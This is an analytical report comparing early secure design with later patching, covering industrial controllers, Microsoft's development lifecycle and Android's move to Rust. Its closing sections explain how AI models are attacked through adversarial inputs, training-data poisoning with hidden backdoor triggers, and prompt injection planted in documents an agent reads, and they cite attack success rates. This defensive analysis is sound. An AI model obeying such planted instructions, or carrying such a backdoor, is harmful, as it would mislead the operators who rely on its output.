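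Because equipment lasts so long, compatibility remains a problem for many years. A plant with 150 controllers that each last 15 years would replace ten a year. If every new controller can verify commands, 100 old ones will remain after five years and 50 after ten. The new ones may also have to accept unverified commands to work with the old ones. In that case, an attacker on the network could send commands to all 150 until the last old controller is replaced, 15 years after the maker solved the problem. Real plants replace equipment less evenly, but NIST's figure of 10 to 15 years for a typical OT component makes the example realistic.

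Operators are also slow to install patches. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 MicroLogix 1400 controllers, made by Rockwell Automation, with a buffer overflow that had been publicly known since January 2018. More than seven years later, their owners had still not installed a safe version. The researchers suspect that owners want to avoid downtime and fear that a patch will disrupt a working process, but they did not ask the owners. Their sample probably exaggerates the problem, since a company that leaves a controller open to the internet is likely to be careless about patches too.

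Some owners may not know about the flaws. Rockwell still offered a firmware version with another known flaw for download in 2025, apparently without a warning. Owners who do know have some reason to hesitate before patching. Forescout found that makers often release incomplete patches, which can lead researchers and attackers to new flaws.

Buyers could not rely on certification to avoid weak products, because 74% of the product families in OT:ICEFALL had some form of security certificate. Wetzels and colleagues blame how auditors test. An auditor may give a controller credit for authentication because its engineering software asks for a password. If only the software on the engineer's laptop checks the password, an attacker can bypass that software and send commands straight to the controller. Auditors also often leave out proprietary protocols, which take a long time to decode, and when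 a product applies for a higher certification level, they seldom recheck the requirements it has already met.

When a patch would require revalidating a system, the existing certificate or approval can also become a reason to leave the old version in place.

Many operators instead protect the edge of the network with firewalls and monitoring. Rodda and Mavroudis call this pragmatic, since changing the equipment may be far too expensive. It is probably the best many plants can do for now. But the controllers behind the firewall remain defenceless, and at Davis-Besse a single data line bypassed the firewall. Limited damage may have made this approach look adequate. An owner who has lost some displays for an afternoon, or found a slogan on a screen, will struggle to justify replacing every controller.

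Finally, operators often cannot find out what they are running. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), which CISA wrote with three US defence bodies, argues that makers build software much faster than they can learn how it will behave. The agencies blame decades of spending on producing software without similar spending on analysing it. They want operators to be able to find out reliably what a system will do in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions before they switch it on.

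Operators mostly have to rely on the maker's assurances, monitoring, and a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. The agencies consider these useful but insufficient for critical infrastructure. Makers often describe components vaguely or leave them off the list, and legal and policy obstacles prevent operators from examining the software closely.

In 2014 and 2019, researchers reported flaws in the protocols of ProConOS, a program that runs the control logic inside many controllers. The official notices named only Phoenix Contact, the company behind ProConOS, but Wetzels and colleagues later identified products from a dozen other makers that were also at risk. In 2016 someone had reported one of the flaws as a new problem in a Yokogawa controller, apparently without realising that it was the same flaw. An operator with any of these products could have read all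 the notices about ProConOS and still not known that they applied to their plant. Owners of Unitronics controllers had a similar difficulty, because other companies sold some of the controllers under their own names.

NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) still describes the gap as widening. The agencies make a good case that the gap hides flaws from the people who depend on the software, though they are also asking for more government research money. Better analysis would not have solved every problem, because people could already discover without new tools that Modbus accepts commands from anyone and that "1111" is a weak password. An operator who knew both facts could change the password in a few minutes, but might have to wait years for the budget and the outage needed to replace the Modbus equipment.

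## Did building security in early work better than repairing later?

Building security in early probably worked better than repairing later. The clearest evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, where memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program handles memory, such as buffer overflows) fell by more than four-fifths in the five years after Google began writing new code in safer languages. Microsoft also reported far fewer serious flaws after it changed how it developed software, although much of the work behind its best-known figures came late. The popular claim that a late repair costs up to 100 times as much as an early one has much less support.

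### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

After Gates's memo of January 2002, Microsoft sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming. Work on Windows Server 2003 almost stopped meanwhile, according to *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (Swoyer, 2003). Microsoft later turned this emergency effort into a routine, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and began to require it for any software that handles personal data, connects to a network or is used in an organisation. Lipner and Howard (2005) describe the steps from inside the company in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*.

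Training comes first, because new graduates rarely know how to write secure code. Even those who have taken a security course are more likely to have studied encryption than buffer overflows. Every engineer attends a refresher each year, typically for half a day. When a project begins, a central security team assigns it an adviser, who stays until release.

During design, developers build a threat model. They list what the software must protect, how someone could reach it and what harm could follow, then choose a countermeasure for each threat. For example, a vendor of the program that passes vibration readings to the electricity company's generator model would want to protect the accuracy of those readings. An attacker could send false readings over the network, so the vendor might make each sender prove its identity, and later have testers try to get a forged reading accepted. Developers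 also reduce the attack surface, meaning the parts of a program that an outsider can reach, by switching off features that few customers need. Microsoft's security team thought threat modelling was the most valuable step, but this was an opinion, since nobody can count the flaws that a good design prevented.

C's standard library of functions, or ready-made pieces of code, dates from a time when computers were less connected and attacks were rarer, and some of its functions copy data without checking that it fits. Microsoft's *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Banned Function Calls* bans a list of functions from new code and tells developers to remove them from old code over time. In 2009 the company decided to add memcpy to the list. This function copies a given number of bytes to a place in memory without checking how much room is there, while the safer replacement requires the programmer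 to state the size of the space. In *Microsoft Bans Memcopy()*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2009) approved of the ban but pointed out that it does nothing to secure existing code.

Developers also run tools that scan the code for common errors, and "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it fails. Colleagues review the code by hand because the tools miss some errors. Once the software is complete enough for customers to try, the whole team does a "security push", another round of review and testing that includes any code from earlier versions.

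The central security team conducts a final review two to six months before the product is finished. It questions the developers, rechecks bugs that they had dismissed as harmless and, for a major product, tries to break in. If it finds a pattern of flaws, the developers must fix both the flaws and their cause, such as poor training. If the team finds many flaws when trying to break in, Lipner and Howard take it as a sign that the earlier steps failed. They don't regard break-in attempts as a way to make software secure. The US Air Force's panel had reached a similar view of testing and patching in 1972.

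### How many fewer flaws did Microsoft have?

Microsoft mostly measured its progress in security bulletins, the notices that announce one or more flaws and their patches. Microsoft published early results for three products in 2004, and the company later gave Microsoft customers a longer comparison for Windows:

| Comparison | What Microsoft counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
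| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, first 320 days of each | Bulletins rated critical or important | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Windows Server 2003 and its predecessor, first two and a half years of each | Vulnerabilities | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| SQL Server 2000, 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 7 | 1 | 86% |

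The improvement in Windows looks smaller over a longer period. Microsoft (2005) put it at 63% for critical and important vulnerabilities in the first year, between the two figures in the table. The three figures count different things, so they can't be strictly compared, but anyone who had seen only the first 320 days would probably have expected too large an improvement.

Bulletins are also a poor unit for counting flaws, because one bulletin can cover several. Network Computing's *Microsoft Discloses Huge Number Of Windows Vulnerabilties* describes one from April 2004 that covered four new flaws. If Microsoft grouped flaws more often than it had in 2000, the number of bulletins would have fallen even if the number of flaws had not.

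Some of the improvement came from safer default settings. Howard (2003) explains in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* that Microsoft switched off less common services, including the web server that Code Red had attacked. A flaw in a service that isn't running is much harder to exploit, so it may get a lower rating. In a 2004 bulletin, Microsoft rated one flaw critical on Windows 2000 and Windows XP but low on Windows Server 2003. A count of critical and important bulletins for Windows Server 2003 would leave out that flaw, even though the programmer's mistake was still in the product. Safe defaults are part of secure by design, and they did make customers safer, but the count can't show how much the code itself had improved.

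Microsoft had also improved its compiler and Windows' memory management, making some overflows harder to exploit. The company listed these changes among the reasons for its progress, along with training, threat modelling and reviews, but did not try to separate their effects.

The timing of the work is a bigger obstacle to using these figures as proof that early security works best. Microsoft held the security push for Windows Server 2003 when the software was already functionally complete, which Lipner and Howard call a "historical accident". Customers were already using SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000 when Microsoft searched them for flaws. These results therefore support a thorough search before attackers find the flaws, but they provide little evidence about whether the search should start on the first day. Fewer flaws might also have turned up in SQL Server and Exchange because people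 had already found the easy ones.

Windows Vista is a better test because Microsoft developed it under the SDL. In *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, Howard (2008) reported that Vista had about 50% fewer vulnerabilities than Windows XP with Service Pack 2, although it contained more code. Computerworld's *Microsoft* article reported that outside analysts questioned the company's method for the first-year figures, which put Vista's flaws at 66. Howard listed many such objections, including that the person counting worked for Microsoft, and replied that vulnerability counts were "the only concrete metric we have".

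Fuzzing tests by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, which Lipner cites in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, provide a little outside support, as they also found significantly fewer flaws. All the comparisons show improvement, and changes in counting seem unlikely to explain all of them. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and in 2005 Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to make conclusive claims.

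### Why Android improved without a rewrite

Around 2019, Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code, while most of the old C and C++ code stayed in place. According to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024), memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019, or 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, to a projected 36 in 2024, or 24%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

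The share of memory-safety flaws may have fallen partly because other flaws became more common. If the percentages and the counts cover the same flaws, Android had about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 150 in 2024, and flaws unrelated to memory safety rose from about 70 to 114. The large fall in memory-safety flaws still looks real, but a memory-safe language does not prevent other mistakes, such as forgetting to check a user's permission.

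Google's decision to leave the old code alone, despite its flaws, came from a simulation that drew on a study of how long vulnerabilities survive, according to Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here's why*. Google (2024) explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that the number in a given batch of code falls exponentially as people find and repair them. If a batch starts with *N* flaws and a flaw survives for λ years on average, about *N* × e^(−*t*/λ) flaws remain after *t* years, so half of them are gone after about 0.69λ years (their half-life).

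Suppose a system written in C has 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Each year people find and repair 20% of them, so half the flaws in any batch of code are gone after about three years. But new code adds 200 flaws a year, as many as people remove, so the total stays at 1,000. The company then switches to a safe language for new code, which cuts the yearly addition to 20. After one year 820 flaws remain, after two years 676 and after five years about 395, although nobody has rewritten any old code. The total eventually settles at 100.

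If the company had instead kept writing new code in C and rewritten a tenth of the old code each year, it would have removed 30% of the flaws a year at best, and the total would have settled at about 670. Rewriting old code is expensive and achieves little while new code keeps adding flaws.

Howard gave nearly the opposite advice in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, under the heading "Fix Old Code First". The two companies may have had different problems. Flaws in old code get fixed only if somebody looks for them, and much of Microsoft's old code was written when few people did.

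They also disappear only if owners install the patches. Phones usually receive updates over the internet, but the MicroLogix controllers that Rodda and Mavroudis found online still had an overflow vulnerability that had been publicly known for more than seven years. Google's approach would greatly help the maker of a new controller, but not a plant that keeps the old one and never patches it.

### Did the safer language slow Google down?

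Google's 2025 figures suggest that using a safer language can save developers time, although developers often expect security to slow them down, as Microsoft's month of training did. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size made by Android's own developers, many of whom used both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers also had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

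The comparison is fairly careful, but Google did not assign the work at random. Developers may have used Rust more often for new, self-contained parts of Android and C++ for changes to complicated old ones. The figures also leave out the effort of learning Rust and making it work with the existing code. Vander Stoep works on Android security, so he has some stake in the result. Even so, if Rust had seriously slowed the team down, less review time and fewer reversed changes would be surprising.

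Google also found far fewer memory-safety flaws in the Rust code. By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, a buffer overflow that they repaired before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The estimate for Rust depends on a single flaw, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the Rust code held another 99 undiscovered flaws, its rate would be 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

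The near miss happened because Rust lets developers suspend some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", for example to communicate with hardware. These sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the overflow because it leaves guarded gaps around large blocks. Google therefore keeps such protections alongside the safer language.

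### Does a late repair cost 100 times as much?

Advocates of early security often say that the cost of repairing a flaw multiplies with each stage of development, reaching 100 times the original after delivery. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced and tested this claim in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016). Nearly every citation they found led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or his related work. Boehm used figures from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when programmers still worked with punched cards. The original data points are not public, and for two of the sources it is unclear whether "cost" means working time or money.

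Later writers made the evidence look stronger than it was. A table in a 2004 report by NASA staff listed nine apparent studies of the cost of errors, with cost multipliers as high as 1,000. Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used real project data. Four of the other entries were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and the figure of 1,000 had no source.

The better evidence is mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported late-to-early repair ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 for large projects, without publishing their data. At NASA's Johnson centre, some kinds of non-critical defect took 1.2 hours to repair early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Boehm had found a much smaller increase in small projects.

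For their own test, Menzies and colleagues used records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The developers logged their working time in minutes, and for each defect they noted the stage at which it arose and the stage at which they removed it. The researchers then divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. The result includes the time needed to notice a problem, repair it and check the repair. These are the median times in minutes:

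| Where the error arose | First review | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 | Too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Most of these differences were too small or too variable to be statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to resolve at the first review and 24 minutes in tests of individual units. Even the slowest repairs did not take dramatically longer in later stages. For requirements errors, 90% of repairs took at most 42 minutes at the first review and at most 126 minutes, three times as long, in system tests.

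The study's one large gap is that its records stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the old figures showed a steep rise even before delivery, so the rise should have appeared in their data too. This is a good argument against a universal multiplier, but it leaves the cost of repairing a delivered product unknown.

The projects were also unusually well run. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews, and the developers removed 44% of defects before coding. The researchers disclosed that two of the four worked for the institute that created the method. Most projects were small, with a median length of about two months. The results can't show what happens when a team skips early checks, and they don't separate security flaws from other defects.

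### Coding errors and design errors

In the table, design errors take barely longer to repair than coding errors. But "design error" here means a mistake made in the design stage of a project, and most of the projects were short. Few of those mistakes were probably as serious as leaving authentication out of Modbus. Menzies and colleagues accept that delaying a repair may still be very expensive when the basic architecture is wrong. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose builders must settle the ship's design early but can keep revising the software for its lifts and radar displays.

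Fixing a coding error such as a buffer overflow may take only a few changed lines, even years later, but getting those lines into every plant is expensive. Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to repair an overflow in a controller. If the maker finds it before release, the repair takes only those 15 minutes. If the maker finds it afterwards, and 200 plants each spend two working days testing and installing the patch, the repair takes another 400 working days. The operators do nearly all of that work, so it would hardly show in the maker's costs.

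A design error can be worse, because a patch may not fix it. Owners of Siemens's older S7-300 controllers, for example, had to replace them or accept the risk of forged commands, an expense that measuring developers' time would leave out. The case for early work in plants is therefore strongest for decisions that other equipment will depend on, such as how a controller recognises an authorised command. For an ordinary coding error, finding it before delivery matters most, and the exact stage of development seems to matter much less.

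### Why other makers may not get the same results

Microsoft and Google could afford large changes. Few makers of industrial controllers could nearly stop work on a major product for a month, or run a central team to review everything they sell. Lipner and Howard believed that the SDL would not add unreasonable costs at other companies, and they suggested that smaller ones could buy training from outside. But they didn't say how much Microsoft had spent, so other companies can't check whether they could afford the same.

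Both companies also controlled most of the code they wanted to improve. Where Google lacks that control, Android has benefited less. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) shows that about 50 of that month's flaws were in parts from chip makers and other hardware companies. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes an even larger set of repairs. These monthly totals include components that Google's own series leaves out, and better search tools, including AI, can raise the totals even if developers make no new mistakes. But they show that a phone can still need many patches after its main supplier has adopted a safer language.

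Progress can be slow even in a company's own devices. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that in 2026 Google added one Rust component to its phone's modem firmware, which otherwise contains tens of megabytes of C and C++ code. Industrial controllers are in a similar position, since all the firmware Forescout examined was in C, C++ or assembly. The generator model's vendor has even less control because it depends on sensors and controllers that other companies made years earlier.

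Microsoft changed course only after embarrassing public failures, and Swoyer called its security campaign a "public relations mea culpa". Those failures gave its leaders a strong reason to support the work, and Windows had so many flaws that it was easy to improve. A maker that has never had a public failure might lack that motive, and one that already takes care with security might gain less. Nobody can say how many flaws Windows would have had if Microsoft had carried on as before, because there was no control case for comparison.

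Finally, both companies understood the flaws they were trying to prevent. Microsoft could ban memcpy because engineers knew how an unchecked copy causes an overflow, and Rust's designers could write rules that prevent the same error automatically. Training and reviews may help with less familiar problems, but the large fall in Android's memory-safety flaws depended on knowing the cause and having a remedy that works every time a developer uses it.

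## Are AI weaknesses like the old software flaws?

AI weaknesses resemble the old software flaws more in their causes than in their remedies. The programs around a model can have buffer overflows, weak passwords and excessive permissions like any other software, and the same fixes work. But a model can also give a wrong or harmful answer because of its training or its input, and nobody has found a fix for that as dependable as a memory-safe language or a parameterised query.

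### The case for treating AI as software

Lai and Spring describe AI as "software that does fancy data processing", and most of an AI system in a plant fits that description. The electricity company's generator model is a file of numbers on a server. An ordinary program opens the file, fetches sensor readings from a database, does the arithmetic and displays a forecast. Each of these parts can have ordinary flaws with well-known fixes.

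Lai and Spring complain that AI developers have often skipped the remedies. They want programs that open model files to be written in memory-safe languages and to guard against malicious code in the files. They also want AI flaws to have CVE numbers and software bills of materials to list models and their data.

The best argument for doing this work first is that attackers can choose their route. If the server still has its default password, an attacker could log in and change the generator's forecast without knowing anything about AI. Making the model resist false readings would not stop them. Ordinary repairs are also a safer choice, because engineers know they work and one repair often blocks many different attacks.

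Some attacks on AI succeed mainly because of an ordinary mistake. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that turn a visitor's question into an SQL command. The application runs whatever the model writes, through an account that can read and change every table in the database. A visitor with no direct access to the database can then ask the chatbot to delete records. A parameterised query is little help because the model writes the structure of the command. But the operator could apply the old principle of least privilege and give the chatbot an account with read-only access to two or three tables.

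Experts' priorities also give CISA's view some support. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. They argue that older security practices alone cannot fully protect the most advanced AI. Yet none of their top ten priorities is to make models themselves resist false inputs or injected instructions. The list includes sharing information about incidents, limiting what AI agents may do and protecting model files from theft. They disclose that several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, which gives them some reason to stress the limits of older practices.

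CISA's argument is weakest where an attacker can reach the model without breaking into anything. For example, an attacker can send a company a document, which is easier than breaking into its server. If a language model reads the document, a secure server may not help much.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give the wrong output. Lai and Spring mention inputs that hide objects from security camera software or make self-driving cars misbehave.

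An invented example shows how small changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a much simplified generator model takes 200 readings, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, and adds the results. It raises an alarm if the total is above 10, and a failing generator scores 12. An attacker then changes every reading by 0.3 units, too little for staff to notice, and always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by 0.015, so all 200 lower it by 3. The failing generator now scores 9, which is too low to raise the alarm.

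Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.2. A maker who tested the model only with random errors could reasonably conclude that it was very reliable. Real models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, but many also have far more inputs. A photograph can contain millions of values, and tiny changes to them can add up in much the same way.

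Ordinary programs also check their inputs, and can reject a temperature of 5,000 degrees or a letter where a number belongs. This check fails against adversarial inputs because each altered reading is believable by itself. Lai and Spring accept that the two problems differ in practice, even if they are similar in concept.

The repair is also different. A programmer can find and correct the line that copies data without checking its length. The generator model has no such line, because its weights came from training and it may be working exactly as its maker intended. The maker can retrain it on altered examples, but an attacker can look for other alterations that still work.

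For the generator, however, CISA's order of priorities makes sense. The attacker would need access to the sensors or their network to change many readings at once, and someone with that access could probably do more harm with a simpler attack. Authenticating each sensor and detecting tampering on the network would make this attack much harder. A security camera is more exposed because an attacker can change the scene in front of it without touching a computer.

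Models can also develop weak spots without any attacker. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a programme in which the US intelligence community's research agency studied hidden faults in models. They found that models sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows show both. A model that predicts generator failures could similarly learn to expect them only in cold weather if most of those in its records happened in winter. An attacker who discovered such a shortcut could exploit it without tampering with the model.

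### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means changing what a model does by tampering with the data it learns from or retrieves. Suppose an attacker edits the generator model's past records so that months of normal operation always follow a certain rare vibration pattern. The model learns that the pattern is harmless. It performs well in tests because the test data rarely contains the pattern, but it gives no warning when a generator with that vibration is about to fail.

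Security researchers call a hidden response like this a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it a trigger. A backdoor resembles the trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Multics, but it is even harder to find. An expert could read the Multics program, whereas a model is a large set of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

Ordinary security is again a good defence for the generator model. The electricity company owns the records, so it can limit who edits them and log every change. A company that makes large language models has much less control over its training data, because it uses huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

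Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared.

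The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data, which came to about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of that data would have to write about 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study, which is far harder than writing 250.

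The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. This result may be more relevant to a utility that buys a model and adapts it with its own documents.

The study has important limits:

- Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. Anthropic points out that earlier work had found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.
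- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the same number of documents would be enough for much larger ones.
- Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that companies give a model before release. When they continued to train a model with a different backdoor on clean text, the effect slowly weakened.
- The attacker has to get the documents into the training data in the first place, which Anthropic considers the main difficulty.

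Later evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. In one experiment, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean later training deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors from a model's first stage of training could survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though they were much weaker when very little of the data was poisoned. A maker therefore can't assume that its normal training will always remove a backdoor.

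Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first. The maker can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards, knowing what such attacks look like. But the maker has to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of words, and if it misses them, it may have no good way to repair the model. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. The repairs they studied reduced the danger, but nobody could be sure the model was clean.

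They describe two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's numbers, which is fast but much less effective on large models. The other works backwards to find an input that acts as a trigger. This was arguably the more successful method, but it takes a lot of computing, and large language models have too many possible triggers for the search to be practical.

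A maker that knows which records are bad can remove them and retrain the model. This may be affordable for a small predictive model, though the operator would have to test the new version before relying on it. Retraining a large language model would be very expensive.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a language model follows an instruction that someone placed in material it was only supposed to read. Suppose a utility uses a language model to read contractors' reports and draft work orders. The application joins the developer's instructions, an employee's request and the contractor's report into one text. The model then predicts each new token from everything before it.

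Labels can mark where the report begins and ends, but they only influence the model's prediction, and nothing forces the model to treat the report purely as information. If the contractor hides an instruction in the report to record a skipped inspection as complete, the model may follow it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who wrote a text mainly by how it sounds, even when its label names a different source.

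Unlike someone who alters vibration readings, this contractor needs no access to the utility's network, because sending reports is part of the job. CISA's argument is therefore much less convincing here.

### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Many security experts compare prompt injection with SQL injection because in both, a system treats data as commands. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the comparison is dangerous.

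Parameterised queries work because a database treats commands and data differently. A language model makes no such distinction, and David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, or they can mark outside text as data, but the technology does not enforce the distinction. He concludes that there may never be a complete remedy.

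*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains the difference through grammar. SQL's strict rules let a program tell exactly which part of a query is the command, but English has no rule that separates an instruction from a description. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

David C prefers to describe a language model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. In the utility's case, the contractor cannot file work orders but the model can. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit what the system can do when the model is fooled, and to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a company cannot accept the remaining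 risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

He also fears that history will repeat itself. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves, and developers improved their habits only after a decade of breaches. He says the flaw is now rare in websites, which seems a little generous given the campaign behind CISA's 2024 alert. The dates strengthen his warning, though, because the attacks peaked about six years after MySQL began to support a remedy, parameterised queries. Developers who put language models into their products today have no such remedy to adopt.

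### Could a different kind of model solve it?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in the usual kind of language model. Such a model turns trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same kind of numbers and processes them together. Imagine a detector that looks at these numbers and guesses whether they came from a trusted source. If half of the text is trusted, even the best possible detector will be wrong at a rate of

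*E* = ½ × (1 − *D*)

where *D* measures how different the two groups of numbers are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If *D* is 0.98, for example, the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. It can be perfect only if the groups never overlap.

Single words are certain to overlap, since "close" and "valve" can appear in both an instruction and a report. But a model also uses the surrounding text, which might separate the groups. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that some overlap remains at that stage. They add that people can write the same request in endless ways, while training can cover only some of them. Their result rules out a guarantee for this kind of model but does not show how often attacks would succeed.

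The proof also doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which an ordinary program outside the model decides which actions to allow. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, which engineers brought under control over about three decades by changing hardware, operating systems and languages. One of those changes, hardware that could mark memory as data, existed early on in Multics.

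Researchers have begun to try something similar inside models. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a way to make a model represent each word differently depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. This made attacks less successful on several models without making them less useful. But some attacks still succeeded, and the researchers tested it only in single exchanges, where it is clear which text is instructions and which is data.

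The line between data and instructions is often less clear in real work. A maintenance manual is data, but it consists largely of instructions, such as closing a valve before removing a cover. The model has to understand those instructions and pass them on without taking them as commands to itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open question, and adds "if attainable" when it proposes that separation as a research goal. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan think that resistance to prompt injection will require fundamental advances in AI science, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

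Schneier has also argued that people pay too much attention to the injection itself. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first step of a longer attack, so defenders have later chances to stop the attacker. In the utility's case, a supervisor might compare the inspection record with the contractor's time sheet. Like David C's advice, this approach does not depend on the model never being fooled.

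### How much have models improved?

Models have become much harder to fool, which is the best evidence that the problem is not hopeless. In late 2025, an automated attacker that Anthropic built to test its browser agents succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and in 1.4% with the company's newest safeguards added. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against the later Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

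OpenAI has also reported low failure rates, but they depend heavily on where the attack comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack came directly through chat. When the malicious text was in outside content that the model had to process, such as a document, the average failure rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. A model in the contractor example would be reading outside content.

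The companies published these figures about their own products, and the tests differ too much for a strict comparison. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, a result of zero is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers will also go beyond the tested scenarios.

Even a very low attack success rate leaves a flaw exploitable, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a malicious document has a 1% chance of fooling a model, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 200 documents has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. VentureBeat reported that repeated attempts sharply raised the success rate against an earlier Claude model in some settings, even with safeguards. By contrast, a parameterised query in the right place blocks SQL injection no matter how many times an attacker tries.

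A 1% failure rate may be acceptable in an assistant that summarises reports, since people make mistakes too, but it is much harder to accept in a system that can change a pump's speed.

### Old and new flaws compared

The closest old parallel to prompt injection may be the weakness in Modbus, which is also part of the design. Modbus does not verify who sent a command, but its commands have a fixed format, so engineers could design a new protocol in which every command carries proof of its sender. A company can also check who sent a report before a language model reads it, but that check does not determine which sentences the model will treat as instructions, and even an honest contractor may pass on text from someone else.

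In the table, a model patch means any change to the delivered model, including retraining. The answers for the three AI weaknesses describe what is known in 2026, and new research could change them.

| Flaw | Cause | Does a patch remove it? | Can design remove the whole class? | Can design only limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | A program copies data without checking that it fits | Yes, one flaw at a time | Yes, with memory-safe languages, except where developers switch off the checks | No, except in old code |
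| SQL injection | A program mixes a user's text into a command | Yes, one flaw at a time | Yes, with parameterised queries throughout | No |
| Modbus commands without authentication | The protocol has no way to prove who sent a command | Rarely, because older devices could not use the new version | Yes, in new equipment | Yes, while old equipment stays in service |
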